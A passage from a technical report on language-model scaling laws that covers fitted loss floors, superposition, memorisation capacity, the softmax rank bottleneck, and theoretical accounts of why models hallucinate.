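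The formula also assumes that model size and data act independently. The classical estimation error of about W/n already contradicts this, because it depends on both the number of parameters and the number of examples. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested the assumption on two large sets of runs. They estimated how the benefit of extra data changes with model size, which should be zero under the additive formula. It was not zero anywhere in the grid, and extra text mostly helped larger models more. They therefore propose

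$$L = E + \left(A\,N^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}\right)^{k}$$

which is the older formula when k = 1. On the two sets of runs, k came out between 0.31 and 0.45. For the largest models in the team's own runs, which they had kept out of the fit, the average prediction error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

### The floor is an extrapolation

The new formula also changes the floor, E. The table uses Videau and colleagues' rounded constants to calculate the loss that the largest model in each grid would approach with unlimited text. Farseer is a set of 404 runs that another team published.

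| Runs | Formula | E | Size term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer, 6.4 billion parameters | Additive | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Farseer, 6.4 billion parameters | With exponent k | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Meta's own, 4.9 billion parameters | Additive | 1.75 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Meta's own, 4.9 billion parameters | With exponent k | 1.14 | 0.78 | 1.92 |

For Farseer, the two formulas agree on the sum of the floor and the approximation error, but the approximation error is 0.11 under one and 0.53 under the other. Videau and colleagues do not take the value of 0.03 as evidence that the floor is almost zero. None of their runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the sum but not how much of it is approximation error. On DeepMind's original runs, k was much closer to 1 and the two formulas predicted about equally well.

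No training run has come near the loss floor. Under the main re-fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, reducing the model-size and data terms to 0.005 each would take about 210 trillion parameters and 2.3 quadrillion tokens.

Even with one formula and one set of runs, different constants can fit almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of runs. The standard procedure, which starts a search from a grid of points and keeps the best result, gave fits between 2% and 180% worse than the best possible fit. They looked for other constants that fit at least as well as the standard result and extended the curves to 300 times the largest computing budget in the data. The amount of computation needed to reach the same loss differed between these curves by a factor of 14 to 146. The poor search explains only some of this spread, since two fits within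 1% of the best one differed by a factor of 75 in a synthetic example. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the additive formula fits DeepMind's runs well, but its predictions for larger runs get worse as the gap in computation grows.

*Predict before you train* (2026) fits the additive formula to 136 runs of models that sort particle data into 210 classes. No predictor can do this task perfectly, so the floor is known to be positive. The fitted value of E was 10^(−12), the lowest the search allowed, but anything from 0 to about 0.2 was consistent with the data.

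Some researchers argue that the floor for text is near zero because long sequences rarely repeat in training data, but a sequence with one observed continuation in a sample can have many possible continuations under the distribution. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) notes that almost every sequence of 4,095 tokens occurs only once in a training set, and suggests that a formula with a floor near zero may therefore be more accurate for models that read long contexts. Sequences of 100 coin tosses are also almost all unique in any realistic collection, yet the next toss is still unpredictable.

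Barkeshli and colleagues argue that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition, because language has no true generating process. The fitted loss floor, E, depends on which texts a researcher samples, how the text is split into tokens and how much context the model receives. Their two-layer transformers gave a floor of about 3.2 with 50 tokens of context and 2.8 with 100, compared with 1.8 for DeepMind's much deeper models. Less context raises the Bayes risk, just as hiding one bit of an exclusive-or did. A floor fitted to a family of models can also include approximation error, because any error that all the models share regardless of size becomes part of E.

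### Comparing models without knowing the floor

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies the Bayes risk with the entropy of the next token given its context. Excess risk is never negative, so any model's loss on a text distribution is an upper bound on the Bayes risk, even when its exact value is unknown.

The difference in loss between two models is also a lower limit on the excess risk of the worse one. With the main re-fit, a billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens has a loss of about 2.53, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla. If both losses are right, the smaller model's excess risk is at least 0.56, whatever the entropy of text is.

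Approximation error's share of that gap is harder to establish. An experimenter could train the small model to copy Chinchilla's probabilities, as Ba and Caruana did with speech networks. If the copy reached a loss of 2.3, at least 0.23 of the gap would not be approximation error. If the copy did no better than the original small model, only a proof about the hypothesis class could show that the gap was approximation error.

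### More features than dimensions

One proposed explanation for the size term, whose exact magnitude is uncertain, concerns the model's width. A model has to represent tens of thousands of tokens, and many more concepts, as directions in a space with at most a few thousand dimensions. *Superposition* is the use of overlapping directions to represent more features than there are dimensions.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained a small network to compress a list of up to 10,240 features into m numbers and reconstruct it. Each feature i is active with probability p_i, and its strength is a random number between 0 and 2. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks the weights. They trained until the loss stopped improving and drew new examples at every step, so estimation error contributed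 almost nothing to the loss.

With weak superposition, the network represented only the most common features and dropped the rest. The loss was about 4/3 times the total probability of the dropped features. If p_i falls like i^(−a) with a > 1, the loss falls like m^(−(a−1)). With other frequency distributions, the loss did not follow a power law.

With strong superposition, the network represented every feature, and the loss fell roughly like 1/m for a wide range of frequency patterns, where m is the number of dimensions. This happens because an active feature produces a false signal in every feature whose direction overlaps with its own, and the squared error grows with the squared overlap. For many unit vectors spread evenly through m dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/m, so the typical overlap in 4,096 dimensions is about 0.016.

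Liu and colleagues report that four families of open language models have strong superposition and match this prediction. DeepMind's runs also fit it. Among the models listed by Hoffmann and colleagues, width grows from 640 to 3,584 while the number of parameters, N, grows from 73 million to 6.8 billion, so N rises roughly as width^2.6. A size term that falls as N^(−0.35) therefore falls as width^(−0.92), which is close to 1/m.

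A matching exponent is weak evidence for a cause, however. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the measurements concern the output layer and do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. The two-layer transformers of Barkeshli and colleagues fit the prediction less well. Much of their parameter count N is in the table of token vectors, so N grows only slightly faster than width, and the exponent of 0.35 in N corresponds to roughly 0.4 in width. With so few layers, something other than crowding may limit the loss. But they also found power laws when they trained on random walks whose statistics contained none, which agrees with the claim that the frequencies of features need not cause power laws.

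### How many facts a parameter can hold

No general rule predicts a person's date of birth, so a model that answers from its weights alone has to store that date.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured this capacity in 2024 by training transformers on invented biographies. They generated the facts at random, so they knew how many bits each biography contained. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared around 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits left the capacity unchanged, while rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

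In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings of bits. These strings have no pattern to learn, so any improvement over guessing is memorisation. The amount the models could memorise rose in proportion to their size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the figure only from 3.5 to 3.8. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters can hold about 250 billion bits, or 32 gigabytes.

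These figures are lower limits on what the class can represent, since training found weights that store this much. Counting the possible weight settings gives an upper limit of 16 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision. The true capacity could lie anywhere between these limits, and the effect of repetition shows that part of the shortfall comes from training.

A storage limit would produce a size term if some facts are much rarer than others. Suppose a model stores the K most common facts, and the frequency of the i-th most common fact falls as i^(−1.34). The total frequency of the missing facts then falls as K^(−0.34). If K is proportional to N, this reproduces DeepMind's exponent. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a similar theory in 2023, using separate pieces of knowledge or skill instead of facts. The calculation is the same as for features that a network with weak superposition drops,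 so we cannot tell from the exponent whether a model lacks storage or dimensions.

### The limit set by the output layer

Width also limits language models in a way that theorists can prove. The last layer turns a vector h of d numbers into one score for each token:

$$s_i = w_i\cdot h$$

A GPT-style language model scores token i by taking the dot product of a trained vector $w_i$ with the d-dimensional output of its last layer, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The smallest version of GPT-2 has d = 768 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its score vectors all lie in a 768-dimensional subspace of a 50,257-dimensional space, whatever the earlier layers compute. In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2018), Zhilin Yang and colleagues showed that such a model cannot represent the true distribution if the table of true log-probabilities, with a row for each context and a column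 for each token, has rank greater than d + 1.

Haw-Shiuan Chang and Andrew McCallum gave an example in 2022. Word vectors often form approximate parallelograms, such as king + woman = queen + man. If the relation holds exactly, then in every context

$$P(\text{king})\,P(\text{woman})=P(\text{queen})\,P(\text{man})$$

Suppose a language model computes next-word probabilities by applying softmax to the dot products of a hidden state with the word embeddings, and the embeddings satisfy king + woman = queen + man. Then P(king)P(woman) always equals P(queen)P(man). If the next word in some context is "king" or "woman" with equal probability, the Bayes risk is ln 2, or 0.69. The four probabilities add up to at most 1, so neither product can exceed 1/16, and the lowest loss the model can reach is ln 4, or 1.39. The approximation error for this context is 0.69, and no change to the earlier layers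 reduces it.

Yang and colleagues removed the limit on rank by averaging several softmax distributions, since the logarithm of an average is not a linear function of the scores. On a small corpus with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the measured rank of the outputs rose from 400 to 9,981. On a corpus of a billion words, *perplexity*, the exponential of the loss, fell by more than 5.6 points. The method gave no improvement on text split into single characters, where the vocabulary is smaller than the width and the limit does not apply. This supports their explanation, although it does not prove that rank caused the whole gain on words.

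The limit is mild when only a few tokens are plausible. The geometry is the same as in single-vector search, with tokens in place of documents. If the token vectors are the vertices of a cyclic polytope, a model of width d can approximate any distribution over up to d/2 tokens as closely as desired. For the smallest GPT-2, d/2 is 384. With this arrangement, the differences between scores may be too small to use, as in search.

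A more drastic failure would be a token that can never be the most probable one, which happens if its vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors. In 2022, Andreas Grivas, Nikolay Bogoychev and Adam Lopez wrote algorithms that detect such tokens and applied them to 150 public language and translation models. They found some in 13 models, but the tokens were so rare that they were unlikely to affect quality.

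More recent work confirms that the rank limit holds in commercial models. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues collected score vectors for many prompts through OpenAI's public interface and counted the independent directions among them, which gave widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two older models for under $20. Matthew Finlayson and colleagues used a similar method that year to estimate a width of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo. These experiments measure the size of the representable set but not how much loss the limit causes, which depends on the unknown true probabilities.

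### False answers from classes that miss a distinction

A model can have a low average loss and still state falsehoods, or *hallucinate*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang link generating text to the simpler task of deciding whether a given answer is valid. In the test for this task, half the answers are valid and half are random wrong ones. A language model becomes a classifier if it accepts every answer to which it assigns a probability above 1/M, where M is the number of possible wrong answers.

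Each of the M wrong answers makes up 1/(2M) of the test. If the classifier accepts one, the model produces it with probability above 1/M, more than twice that share. Kalai and colleagues use this to prove that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. The bound includes two correction terms, which are small if there are far more wrong answers than right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

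The theorem separates several causes of classification error. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the cause is missing data. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to predict text is expected to answer at least about 20% of birthday questions falsely. In this report's terms, this is estimation error, which a larger hypothesis class does not remove.

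Kalai and colleagues also blame the way benchmarks score answers. Most give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Wei Xing, of the University of Sheffield, replied in *The Conversation* in September 2025 that users would abandon a chatbot that declined to answer 30% of their questions. A 2024 theorem by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan shows that false output is avoidable in principle. After seeing enough examples of an unknown language, an algorithm can produce only new, valid strings, though it may cover only part of the language.

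Another cause of false output is a class that cannot represent the distinction between valid and invalid answers. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a *trigram model*, which predicts each word from the two before it. One sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" and should end with "her mind". The other begins with "He" instead of "She" and should end with "his mind". The model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it gives both sentences the same probabilities, just as a message-passing network gives the ring and the two triangles the same output. If the two sentences are equally common, the model is wrong half the time. In general, for multiple-choice questions with C options and one right answer, the rate of false output is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest classification error in the class. In the example, C is 2 and the lowest classification error is 1/2,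 so the bound is also 1/2.

It is harder to show that a modern model's errors come from its hypothesis class. Jiao and colleagues describe a proof that a one-layer transformer can represent every next-token probability exactly, but its width has to be on the order of V^(n+1), where V is the vocabulary size and n is the sequence length. For 50,000 tokens and sequences of ten, that is about 10^51. The proof therefore does not show which distinctions a transformer of practical size can represent.

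Kalai and colleagues suggest letter counting as a modern example of a poor model. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in repeated trials. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D" and "EEP" rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word in its chain of thought and correctly answered 1. DeepSeek built both models by further training the same base network, and they share an architecture and use the same tokens. V3's wrong answers therefore show only that it failed with its particular weights and without writing out the steps, not that the architecture cannot count letters.
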